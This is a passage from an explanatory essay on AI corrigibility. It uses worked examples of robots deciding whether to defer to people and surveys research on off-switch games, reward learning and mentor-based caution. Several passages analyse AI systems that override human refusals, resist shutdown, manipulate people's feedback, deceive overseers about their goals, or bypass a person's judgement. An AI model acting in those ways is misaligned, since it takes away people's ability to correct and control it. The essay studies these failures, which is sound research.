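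Carey tested a simple version, in which the robot receives as much reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. It worked when avoiding the shutdown button gave the robot slightly less reward than leaving it alone. But a real robot might find a use for the button's parts, which could make avoiding the button slightly more rewarding. In that case, the robot avoided the button and the human again had an expected loss. Giving the robot a large fixed reward for shutting down was no better, because it then shut down even when it was working properly. Carey left the problem open and called for a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that could shut the system down even if its prior and reward function were both wrong. The rest of the system would need to have no incentive to remove the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it.

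Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a more developed design. It divides the agent's objective into five separate parts: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The parts are weighted so unequally that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. The 10 that Nora's robot hopes to gain belongs to the task, so it could not justify overriding her. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees the whole situation, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The proofs allow for small errors in the parts the agent has to learn. A sign error in the deference part would not be small, but that part is much simpler to check than a prior over all human values. Such an agent would defer even if it were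 certain what people valued.

Letting people change an AI's goals freely carries a different risk, which *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses. An agent that acts while still learning its goal from human feedback may manipulate people into giving feedback that makes the goal easier to achieve. The remedy is a learning process that the agent can't influence, because the correct reward function depends only on facts outside its control. Learning then resembles Bayesian updating. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but their feedback becomes only evidence about those facts. The agent interprets that evidence using its prior, so feedback can't correct the prior.

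### Letting people name their own mistakes

People can often say which of their acts are mistakes. Nora might tell the robot, "When I turn down decaf, that's the craving." As things stand, this wouldn't help, since both accounts could predict her saying it. If Nora did like coffee, she might still say it because she thought it was the responsible thing to say.

The designers could decide that such statements count. Suppose they build in the assumption that a dependent person will admit to the craving 90 per cent of the time, while someone who simply likes coffee will claim to have one 10 per cent of the time. Nora's statement now raises the probability of dependence from 50 to 90 per cent. The assumption also gives the robot a reason to consult her. If it asks whether she has a craving and switches her to decaf only if she says yes, the expected value is

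½ × 0.9 × 60 − ½ × 0.1 × 40 = 25

Switching her without asking is worth 10, so the incentive to defer is 15. Uncertainty about her values can still keep the robot deferential, as long as someone has told it how to interpret what she says about them.

The result depended entirely on the figures of 90 and 10 per cent, which didn't come from Nora's behaviour. They are normative assumptions, like the ones that helped the auctioneer's learner tell a taste for chocolate from a bias. These figures seem sensible, and a friend of Nora's might assume something similar. But the designers would have to settle harder cases too. Suppose Nora asks for coffee every morning and wishes every evening that she could give it up. She gets decaf if the designers' rule favours her evening statements, and coffee if it favours her morning ones. She can't overrule their choice by saying which statements to believe,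 unless they have also decided which of her statements to believe on that question.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the gap between facts and values also applies to the prior over utility functions. An assistance game leaves open which utility function is correct, but someone has to decide in advance what would count as evidence for each.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A learner can account for one kind of human error, a mistaken belief about what the AI did. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes they rewarded the hand when it was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the learner should model what the evaluators believe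 happened and interpret their feedback as a response to that.

In their theory, an evaluator cares about certain features of what happens, and r lists how much each feature is worth to her. If f lists the features that a course of events really has, its true value is f · r, the sum of each feature multiplied by its worth. The evaluator sees only a video and scores it b · r, where b lists the features she believes are present.

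Suppose the features are a grasped ball and a scratched table. She watches the hand hover in front of the ball, believes it has grasped the ball, and gives a score of 10. A learner that knows what she believes concludes that grasping is worth 10 and that hovering, which has neither feature, is worth 0. But if no video shows the table, the learner cannot tell how much she minds a scratch. If it then shows her a video in which she sees both a grasp and a scratch, and she gives a score of 4, it can work out that a scratch is worth −6.

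Lang and Forré prove exactly when such gaps remain. Two candidate lists, r and r + r′, fit the same scores if b · r′ = 0 for every video. They give different values to any possible course of events for which f · r′ is not 0. The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the videos. In the example, her beliefs about the two videos were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and any combination of grasps and scratches is a weighted sum of these.

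Better-chosen questions will resolve some ambiguities that look permanent, but only for a learner that already knows how the evaluator forms her beliefs. Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows everything about the feedback process except r. A learner that thought the evaluator saw the scene accurately would explain the same score of 10 by concluding that she likes hovering. Lang and Forré also point out that some model always fits, however little it explains. Its only feature is "goodness", and it specifies how much goodness each event contains and how much the evaluator believes each video shows. The learner would already have to know the evaluator's values to know that this model was correct.

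They also relax the requirement for an exact model. A learner can use a broader model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts that people use. This is a promising way to reduce how much designers have to assume. But scores alone can't show that a model is broad enough, because wrong models can fit them too.

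This theory also allows the evaluator to be wrong only about what happened. She uses her true values to score whatever she believes she saw. Nora knows whether her cup contains coffee, and a model of her beliefs about coffee would not show whether she was better off drinking it.

### Changing the prior before deployment

Designers can examine and change an AI's prior before the AI is finished. If an engineer finds that the robot's prior gives dependence a probability of 50 per cent, and the engineer thinks 5 per cent would be fairer, the engineer can change it. Yudkowsky's argument applies to an AI that can foresee the change and do something about it, which an AI that isn't running yet can't do.

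The engineer has to be able to find the number, though. A simple Bayesian learner's prior is written down, but a neural network's inductive bias comes from its design and training, and designers usually have to infer it from tests. A test will expose a bad bias only if it includes a case where the bias makes a difference and the testers can recognise the right answer. To test how the robot treats coffee drinkers, they would need their own view about which ones are dependent. A normative assumption requires such a view anyway, so needing one is no objection to testing, but it limits the results to cases that somebody thought of. Tests of a very capable AI may also be unreliable because, according to Yudkowsky, an AI whose goals differ from people's has an incentive to deceive them about its goals.

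The prior may not need to be perfect. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell considers a prior that rules out the true reward function but allows one so close to it that people would still get 99.9 per cent of the value. They would probably do far better with that AI than without it. A robot that was wrong only about coffee might be a near miss of this kind, since it would serve Nora well in everything else, but a robot whose prior favoured the reversed account of her whole life would not be.

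The same exchange includes a disagreement about how much designers gain by writing a rule for learning values instead of writing down the values. Scott Alexander had complained that this only moves the problem up a level, because someone must still get the rule right the first time. Russell replied that by this standard computer science has never made any progress. He said that asking someone to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number is very different from writing down a method for finding square roots and proving that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values it would find.

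One weakness of the comparison with square roots is that designers have no equivalent definition of a person's values. A proof that a square-root method works relies on the definition of a square root, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying it by itself. A person's behaviour can't provide such a check on her values. If designers get the rule slightly wrong, they may discover the mistake only when the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky worries that by then, an AI missing one line of the correct rule would not let anyone add it.

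## Would a more cautious decision rule turn lasting ambiguity into lasting deference?

A robot that maximises expected reward switches Nora to decaf despite her refusal and a 50 per cent risk of leaving her 40 worse off. Many people would call that reckless. Decision theorists have developed more cautious rules, and one of them might make the robot leave the decision to her when it can't resolve its uncertainty.

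Under the *worst-case rule*, or maximin, the robot picks the option whose lowest possible value is highest. Under the *regret rule*, or minimax regret, it compares each option with the best one for each candidate reward function, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Neither rule uses probabilities, so the robot's prior only determines which candidates it considers.

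| | Switch her unasked | Leave her coffee alone | Let her decide (she refuses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if she is dependent | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Value if she likes coffee | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under the worst-case rule, the robot leaves Nora's coffee alone, but it has no preference between asking her and dropping the idea, since both score 0. Under the regret rule, it overrides her refusal, because the regret would be 60 if she is dependent on coffee and keeps drinking it, but only 40 if she loves coffee and loses it. If the robot can choose at random, the regret rule has it switch her with a probability of 60 per cent, which lowers the expected regret to 24 in either case.

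The results are different for Harriet, who approves a hotel only if it is good for her. If its value could be anything from −40 to 60, asking her has no regret, while booking unasked could have a regret of 40 and dropping the idea a regret of 60. A robot following the regret rule therefore asks. Under the worst-case rule, asking and dropping the idea again tie at 0. But if there is any chance that she would approve a bad hotel by mistake, asking could lead to −40, so the robot drops the idea without mentioning it.

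### Where to put the zero

The worst-case rule protected Nora only because leaving things as they were counted as 0 on both accounts. Suppose the robot instead scores the best option on each account as 0. If she is dependent, decaf scores 0 and coffee −60. If she likes coffee, coffee scores 0 and decaf −40. Her preferences on each account are the same as before, but the worst outcome of switching is now −40 and the worst outcome of leaving her coffee alone is −60. The worst-case rule, like the regret rule, therefore has the robot switch her to decaf. These scores are the regrets from the table with a minus sign, because the regret rule is the worst-case rule with the best available option on each account scored as 0.

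If a robot judges each option by its worst outcome, its choice depends on where zero is set on each account of Nora's values, and her behaviour can't show which zero is right. Maximizing expected reward avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every option's value on one account raises all the averages equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The robot that judges by the worst outcome spares Nora's coffee only if its designers have told it to measure value from the status quo.

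Measuring from the status quo causes trouble when Nora wants something to change. Suppose she wants an espresso machine, which is worth 40 to her if she likes coffee and −60 if she is dependent. She will approve it either way, so letting her decide has the same worst outcome as installing it unasked, −60. Doing nothing scores 0, so the worst-case robot prefers inaction to deference, and it has the same reason to ignore her if she orders it to install the machine. A robot maximising expected reward would install the machine if it put the probability of dependence below 40 per cent. A worst-case robot would refuse if it considered dependence possible at all, even with a probability of one in a million. Its reluctance to change anything looks like deference only when she wants things left alone.

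### When every reward function is possible

Nora's robot considers only two accounts, and they agree about everything except coffee. Without such limits, as Armstrong and Mindermann warned, every policy risks at least half the worst possible regret. The bound comes from a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a paper about agents whose reward signals may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

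The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. For every true reward function R there is an opposite function, 1 − R. If some sensor fault would turn R into the readings the robot sees, another fault would turn 1 − R into the same readings, so the robot can't tell the two apart. Over t steps, a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the opposite. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R, and m the least. The policy's regrets are then

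M − G under R, and

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the opposite.

A policy's regrets under R and its opposite, −R, add up to M − m, where M and m are the most and least any policy can earn under R. That sum is also the largest regret any policy could have under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of it. Choosing the R with the greatest M − m shows that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the largest possible. If M is 90 and m is 10, for example, a policy that earns 90 under R has a regret of 80 under −R, while one that earns 50 has a regret of 40 under each.

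The bound also applies to deferring. If a person would make the same decisions whichever candidate were correct, letting her decide is just another policy, so under some candidate it is at least half as bad as the worst policy could be.

Escaping the bound requires limits on the candidates. Nora's two accounts are not exact opposites, so choosing at random could bring her robot's largest regret down to 24, less than half of 60. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers could guarantee that some states are free of faults, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and assume a limit on how many other states are faulty. Either restriction has to come from outside the readings.

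### Choosing for the least favourable candidate

In most practical problems, the feedback rules out many reward functions but leaves more than two candidates. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) offers a general method for these problems. It calls the reward functions that fit all the feedback the *feasible set*. Lazzati and Metelli note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward function, without estimating how badly this could turn out. In their method, the learner calculates the loss from each possible choice under every member of the set, then makes the choice whose largest loss is smallest. The largest loss for that choice measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

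For planning, the loss is regret. The feasible set for Nora contains the two accounts, so if her robot can't choose at random, its best choice is to switch her to decaf, with a remaining loss of 40. When the remaining loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee. More feedback from Nora could never reduce the 40, because both accounts predict all the feedback she would give.

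They don't consider deferring as a task, but they do consider imitation, which gives the opposite answer. The loss in imitation is the difference in value between the learner's policy and the policy it is supposed to copy. Copying Nora exactly has no loss under any reward function, so a robot tasked with imitating her would keep buying coffee. It would have the same data, candidates and cautious rule as the planning robot. The only difference is that its designers chose to judge it against what Nora does instead of what would be best for her.

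A robot can also be cautious about its prior without treating every candidate equally. When the designers couldn't decide between a 20 and an 80 per cent probability of dependence, averaging the two priors led the robot to switch Nora to decaf. Under *max-min expected utility*, the robot keeps both priors and rates each option by the lower of its two expected values. Switching Nora to decaf is worth −20 on the first prior and 40 on the second, so the robot rates it at −20 and leaves her coffee alone. But if the designers had been choosing between 45 and 80 per cent, switching would have been worth at least 5, and the robot would have overridden her. The rule protects her only if the designers include a prior below the break-even point of 40 per cent.

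### Handing control to a mentor

Some researchers build deference directly into the design. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who might be a human. Unlike Nora's robot, the agent can see its own rewards, but it is unsure how the world works, including which rewards will follow from acts nobody has tried.

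The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. To make a decision, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If that worst-case value is 0, it calls the mentor. It also calls the mentor when the mentor might do much better. To judge this, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor according to its beliefs, and checks whether the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case value by a randomly chosen margin.

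Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, this agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought of that event. The guarantee covers any event that the agent's models are rich enough to detect. For each such event, the agent has a second model that matches the true one except that the reward is 0 forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. With a high enough β, the second model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or calls the mentor.

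Here, ambiguity that the agent can resolve only by causing the event does hold the agent back permanently. The odds between Nora's two accounts are just as fixed, but her robot averages over the two accounts, while this agent plans for the worse of its two models.

The pessimism has to be extreme to guarantee a low probability of failure. That probability is at most (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the gloomier model's probability divided by the true model's. If w is 1/10 and c is 1/1,000, β must be 0.999999 to lower this bound to 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period, which would in practice raise w.

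The agent stays cautious but mostly stops deferring. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero over time, as the agent learns to get at least as much reward as the mentor does. The agent can even get more. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

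In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from an agent that maximises expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent expects good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L for ever under that plan, the plan's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is therefore enough to bring in the mentor.

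The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them. The probability of this at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10 per cent at the thousandth step and 1 per cent at the millionth. The low-value trigger applies at a finite expected number of steps over the agent's whole life.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure the complexity of an event E by K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise it. The agent will never cause E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so an event whose shortest program is 100 bits long needs an L of about 10³⁰, even before allowing for C. Many of the catastrophes people worry about would probably need a longer program.

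Both proofs show only that the agent leaves it to a mentor to do something for the first time. This is safe if the mentors never cause a catastrophe, which the designers have to assume. The assumption is more modest than it may sound, since a mentor needs to know a safe act but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. If Nora were the mentor and would never give up coffee for good, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never make her do so, whichever account of her is correct. If she is dependent, the agent would also keep supplying her coffee for the rest of her life. It would act this way because the design takes her own conduct as the safe baseline, not because it had worked out that coffee is good for her.

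Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several drawbacks. No computer could run the exact agent, although approximations might be possible. The agent avoids beneficial new behavior as well as harmful new behavior, including performing better than its mentors can. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Leaving some options unranked

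The rules so far let a robot rank any two options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a robot should be able to leave some pairs unranked, because people do. They describe a person as having several utility functions. In one example, an option scores 9.47 on the first function and 3.05 on the second, while another scores 9.1 and 8.88. Neither is better on both, so the person may be unable to say which she prefers, in which case her preferences are *incomplete*.

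Developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people choose even between options they find incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who resolves the trade-offs between such options a little differently each time will sometimes reverse her choice, and will look to the robot like someone who makes random mistakes. A robot that is certain of her utilities then does better to avoid her supervision. If she can say that the options are incomparable, and is otherwise rational, deferring to her is never *dominated*, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is ever better than deferring.

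That is weaker than showing that deferring is best. When the robot can't compare its options, it is undecided, and Benavoli and colleagues assume that it takes no action. Their theory is about conflicts among a person's own utilities, but a designer could use the same rule for conflicts between rival accounts of her. For Nora, switching would score 60 on one account and −40 on the other, and letting her decide would score 0 on both. Neither option dominates, so the rule permits both deferring to her and overriding her. To rule out overriding her, the designer would have to add that the robot should keep to the status quo unless a change is better on every account. The robot would then leave her coffee alone, but it would also refuse to install the espresso machine she asked for.

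For the off switch itself, Benavoli and colleagues instead give *lexical priority* to an instruction to shut down. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers its task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for obeying would fail if the robot had enough work to finish. A bonus of 100, for example, would outweigh one task worth 60 but not two, so a robot with two such tasks left would resist.

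They doubt that a robot would reliably learn this priority from people's choices. If the data did not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot might learn only that people usually prefer it to stay on, and try to prevent shutdowns even when someone ordered one. They propose building in the priority and having the robot learn only the values below it. This robot would obey Nora's order to shut down even if it were certain that she was dependent, so its obedience would not come from ambiguity about her.

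### When caution means not asking

A cautious rule can also remove an AI's reason to ask someone whose answer would be useful. The theorem that free information never has negative expected value assumes an agent that maximises expected reward. Neth points out that agents averse to risk or ambiguity may turn down free information, and so may not defer.

For an example with ambiguity, suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Harriet, so booking it is worth 10 on average. Robbie can ask her by text message, but he can't tell when she is being sarcastic. He thinks the probability that she means what she writes could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. If she writes yes, the chance that the hotel is good for her could be as low as 10 per cent, which would make booking worth −30. If she writes no, she might mean it, so the chance could again be as low as 10 per cent. Under max-min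 expected utility, Robbie would drop the idea after either answer, which is worth 0. Before he hears from her, booking is worth 10 on every prior he considers, so under this rule he does better to book without asking.

Aversion to risk can have a similar effect. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the square, a 90 per cent chance counts as only 81 per cent. This would help Nora, because switching her to decaf at even odds of dependence would score −40 + 0.5² × 100 = −15. The robot would override her only if it thought the probability of dependence was above about 63 per cent, instead of 40 per cent.

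But the same rule can make Robbie avoid Harriet's answer. Suppose a hotel has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 45 to her and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5, and her answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Booking without asking scores

−5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5

If Robbie hears her answer first, he will follow it, since by this rule booking after a refusal scores less than 0. There is then an 88.2 per cent chance that he books a good hotel and a 0.2 per cent chance that he books a bad one. Hearing her answer scores

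−5 + 0.998² × 5 + 0.882² × 45 ≈ 35.0

The robot would rather not hear from Harriet because, as Neth explains, agents who care especially about the worst case give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Here, the risk is that Harriet mistakenly turns down a hotel she would have liked. A robot maximising expected reward, by contrast, would lose nothing by listening to her.

A referee suggested to Neth that perhaps people should not build AIs that use these rules. Neth agrees that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want an AI acting for them to be the same. Maximising expected reward may not guarantee an interest in information either. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and such certainty is unrealistic because exact updating is too demanding. Neth notes that any doubt about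 this, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

Benavoli and colleagues answer a related objection, that an AI may have too little information to assign precise probabilities. They argue that a robot can learn by ordinary Bayesian methods and still conclude that a person's preferences are incomplete. Learning this way would avoid the problem with Harriet's text messages, which arose because Robbie's probabilities were imprecise. But it would not settle what the robot should do when it has learned all it can and the remaining options are incomparable.

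We can test whether a robot's restraint comes from ambiguity by asking what it would do if it became certain that Nora was dependent. A robot following the worst-case rule would switch her to decaf, so its restraint did depend on the ambiguity. But the ambiguity led to restraint only because the designers used the status quo as the baseline, and the robot would have held back even if Nora had never been consulted. A robot that gave lexical priority to her orders would still obey an order to leave her coffee alone, because its designers had given her the authority to decide, whatever she turned out to value.

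## How much deference survives while the evidence is incomplete?

A robot that has learned all it can about a person has no further reason to defer to her, but no real robot will ever have seen everything. Harriet keeps facing new choices, and Robbie keeps learning more about her. If that continued for long enough, it might not matter in practice that Robbie would eventually have nothing left to learn. Whether it matters depends on how fast the incentive to defer disappears and whether anything renews it.

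### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that learns from orders. On each round, a human orders one action and the robot takes whichever action it judges best. Every action has a list of features φ, such as a hotel's price and noise, and its reward is θ · φ, where θ lists how much the human cares about each feature. Only she knows θ. She is noisily rational, which means she orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ / β), where a larger β means more mistakes.

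The robot with the highest expected reward acts on its average estimate of θ. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse, on average, than one that follows every order, and that it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As its estimate approaches the truth, it ends up following only optimal orders.

If β is 2 and one of two options is worth 2 more to Harriet than the other, she orders the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. A robot that has learned her values will overrule the other 27 per cent of her orders, which gains her about 0.54 per order on average.

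In the simulations, the robot had 10 possible actions on each round, each with 10 features, and β was 2. Each feature and each element of θ were drawn at random from a normal distribution. The robot estimated θ by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the value that made the human's past orders most probable. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. When the human made more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage over a fully obedient one was larger but took longer to appear, because noisier orders reveal less about θ.

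These values were fully learnable, and the human kept giving orders. The robot still became less obedient because, once it knew what she wanted, it could learn nothing new from her orders except whether she had made a mistake.

### Why the robot always obeys someone who never errs

Milli and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the best robot follows every order, even if it never learns exactly what she values. Suppose Harriet's past orders show that she cares more about quiet than about price, but not whether she cares twice as much or ten times as much. She now orders a particular room. Before he acts, Robbie discards every θ under which another room would have been better. Her room is best under every remaining θ, so it is also best on average.

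Robbie's remaining uncertainty doesn't affect his choice, since he would book the same room if he knew θ exactly. He obeys because he assumes that she never errs, which is an assumption about her planner. A robot that assumed this about Nora would rule out dependence from the start and keep buying her coffee forever. But the assumption would fail with most people. As soon as someone gave two orders that no single θ could make optimal, the robot would have no candidates for θ left.

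The robot's list of features also affects how much it obeys. In further simulations, a robot that was missing some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes earned less than a fully obedient robot would. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct list, and its advantage still eventually rose to the maximum. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

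They also tested the trial period that Carey later criticised, setting it at ten orders. It improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. But neither a trial period nor a longer list of features would help with Nora, since both accounts of her use the same feature, coffee, and differ only in its sign.

### New situations and changing tastes

The simulated robot faced new options in every round, but θ stayed the same, so what it had learned carried over. A new situation gives a robot a fresh reason to ask only if it involves something whose value the robot hasn't yet learned, or if the person has changed.

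People often don't know their own requirements until they see some results. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with AI on software. In 56 per cent, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An AI can learn these by consulting people as the work proceeds. But an AI could have inferred, from the project alone, 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later.

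Changing preferences can renew uncertainty indefinitely. Suppose Robbie knows that a certain kind of hotel is worth exactly 10 to Harriet today, so he has no reason to ask her about it. Her tastes then drift at random. After a month his estimate has a standard deviation of 5, and this grows with the square root of the time since he last knew. If she always approves the hotels that are good for her, the incentive to defer, Δ, is:

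| Time since Robbie knew her taste | Standard deviation | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 5 | 0.04 |
| 4 months | 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 30 | 7.6 |

If a question causes Harriet 1 unit of bother, Robbie will start asking again during the fifth month. His incentive to ask will keep returning as long as her tastes keep changing. But it is only an incentive to get information, so if Robbie can track the changes by watching which hotels she books for herself, he doesn't need to leave his own decisions to her.

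Robbie must also decide whether an apparent change in preferences is real. *CAPTURE* (2026) considers an assistant that must tell a change in a user's preferences from false entries that someone has planted in the assistant's memory. The assistant can accept the apparent change, reject it or ask. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of deciding wrongly without help exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance of a misleading answer. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 and the chance of a misleading answer is 5 per cent, the assistant should ask when its chance of deciding wrongly without help is above 15 per cent.

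*CAPTURE* assumes that the user's answer is informative, and describes this as close to true by definition, because the user's confirmation is part of what makes a preference count as genuine. That is reasonable for an assistant's memory, but it is a normative assumption. If Nora gradually went from enjoying coffee to depending on it, she would confirm the same preference throughout. This drift would make her robot more uncertain without giving it any reason to ask.

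### Could research on human minds keep pace?

Russell seems to accept that inferring values may be hard in the limit. According to Paul Christiano's account of their discussion, Russell thinks cognitive science may still keep up with progress in AI. At each stage, people would then have a good enough prior to be happy for AIs to pursue the best current guess at human values. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if value learning only has to be a short-term stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science itself.

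Better science could improve the learner's model of the planner. Research on withdrawal might show how cravings affect what people say about coffee, and other studies might show which of their own acts people regard as mistakes. Deciding that a craving should not count as a preference would still require a normative assumption, but that assumption could be better informed and more widely shared.

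The prior also has to be better when the AI has more power. If a shopping robot misjudges cravings, Nora misses her coffee, but an AI that runs a health service could impose the same error on everyone. The science would therefore have to improve fastest when AI was gaining power fastest. On this view, people are safe because the AI's best guess is good, and its deference matters less and less.

Christiano adds a reason not to expect too much from uncertainty. Being unsure what people want is very unlikely to be the reason an AI kills everybody, since people obviously don't want that.

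### Acting now on a conclusion foreseen

Yudkowsky argues that the long wait before an AI finishes learning gives people no protection. If people can predict that an AI will eventually want to run things without them, then an AI that is at least as good at prediction can predict this too. A Bayesian that can predict its own conclusion already believes it, so the AI will act today as it would after seeing all the evidence.

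The second step needs care because, by the rules of probability, a learner's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. Robbie can't think that a hotel has an even chance of suiting Harriet and also expect to become sure that it doesn't. He can foresee that he will know the answer, but not what it will be. That may give him a reason to protect his ability to keep learning, which was the first part of Yudkowsky's case, but he can't act on the answer yet.

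No evidence can change the odds between accounts that make identical predictions, so the learner already knows exactly what those odds will be at the end. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies in full to unidentifiable values, and it can remove the incentive to defer while the learner still has a great deal to learn.

The robot that considered three accounts of why Nora drinks coffee gave 50 per cent to habit, which would lead her to accept decaf, and split the rest between liking and dependence, either of which would lead her to refuse. Suppose switching her to decaf is worth 5 if she drinks coffee out of habit, because decaf is cheaper, and, as before, −40 if she likes coffee and 60 if she depends on it. Asking her and following her answer is then worth ½ × 5 = 2.5.

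- If the other 50 per cent is 35 for liking and 15 for dependence, switching her unasked is worth 2.5 − 14 + 9 = −2.5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so Δ is 2.5 and the robot asks.
- If it is 25 for each, switching her unasked is worth 2.5 − 10 + 15 = 7.5. Δ is then −5, and the robot doesn't ask.

The second robot is just as unsure whether Nora drinks coffee out of habit, and it could find out by asking her one question. But it can foresee that if she refused to switch, there would still be an even chance that she was dependent on coffee, and it would want to switch her anyway. Since neither answer would change its decision, it has no reason to ask.

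Yudkowsky's first step assumes that the AI can foresee where its learning will lead. He thinks an AI that reasons at a high human level could do this, and perhaps a less capable one could too. Nora's robot only needs to work out what it would do after each of two answers, which should be easy for a system that plans ahead.

The AI's incentive to stay switched on and learn also depends on its expecting the learning to go well. In the invented scores from Yudkowsky's example, the AI expected 100 from learning first and 70 from shutting down. If it gave the learning a probability p of working, and expected 0 otherwise, it would accept shutdown whenever p was below 70 per cent. Ordinary uncertainty about values wouldn't lower p, because the learning is meant to resolve it. The AI would have to doubt the learning process itself, for instance because its software might contain a bug, and be unable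 to correct for the fault.

### Facts that only the human knows

A robot that knew Harriet's values perfectly might still need her to tell it about the building site next to the hotel. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this separate reason to defer. In their version of the game, the human and the AI want the same thing and both know what every outcome is worth, but each sees only part of the situation.

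In one example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits either the older version or the newer one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
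| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

She can't see the code, so if the AI always asks, she will approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only when the code is modern. She then knows that a question means modern code, and she approves it only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to 1.75. The AI bypasses her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and they have the same goals.

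Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to. One might expect that telling the human more would always strengthen deference, but they found a counterexample with three versions and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
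| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When she can see only the first digit of the version, the AI's best policy is to ask every time, which is worth 1. When she can see the whole number, its best policy is to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3. On version 1.1 she should approve type B and refuse type A, but she can't see the type. If the AI asks only about type B, she can infer the type from being asked. Her better information makes her judgement about type B more useful, and the AI uses that judgement by saving its questions for type B.

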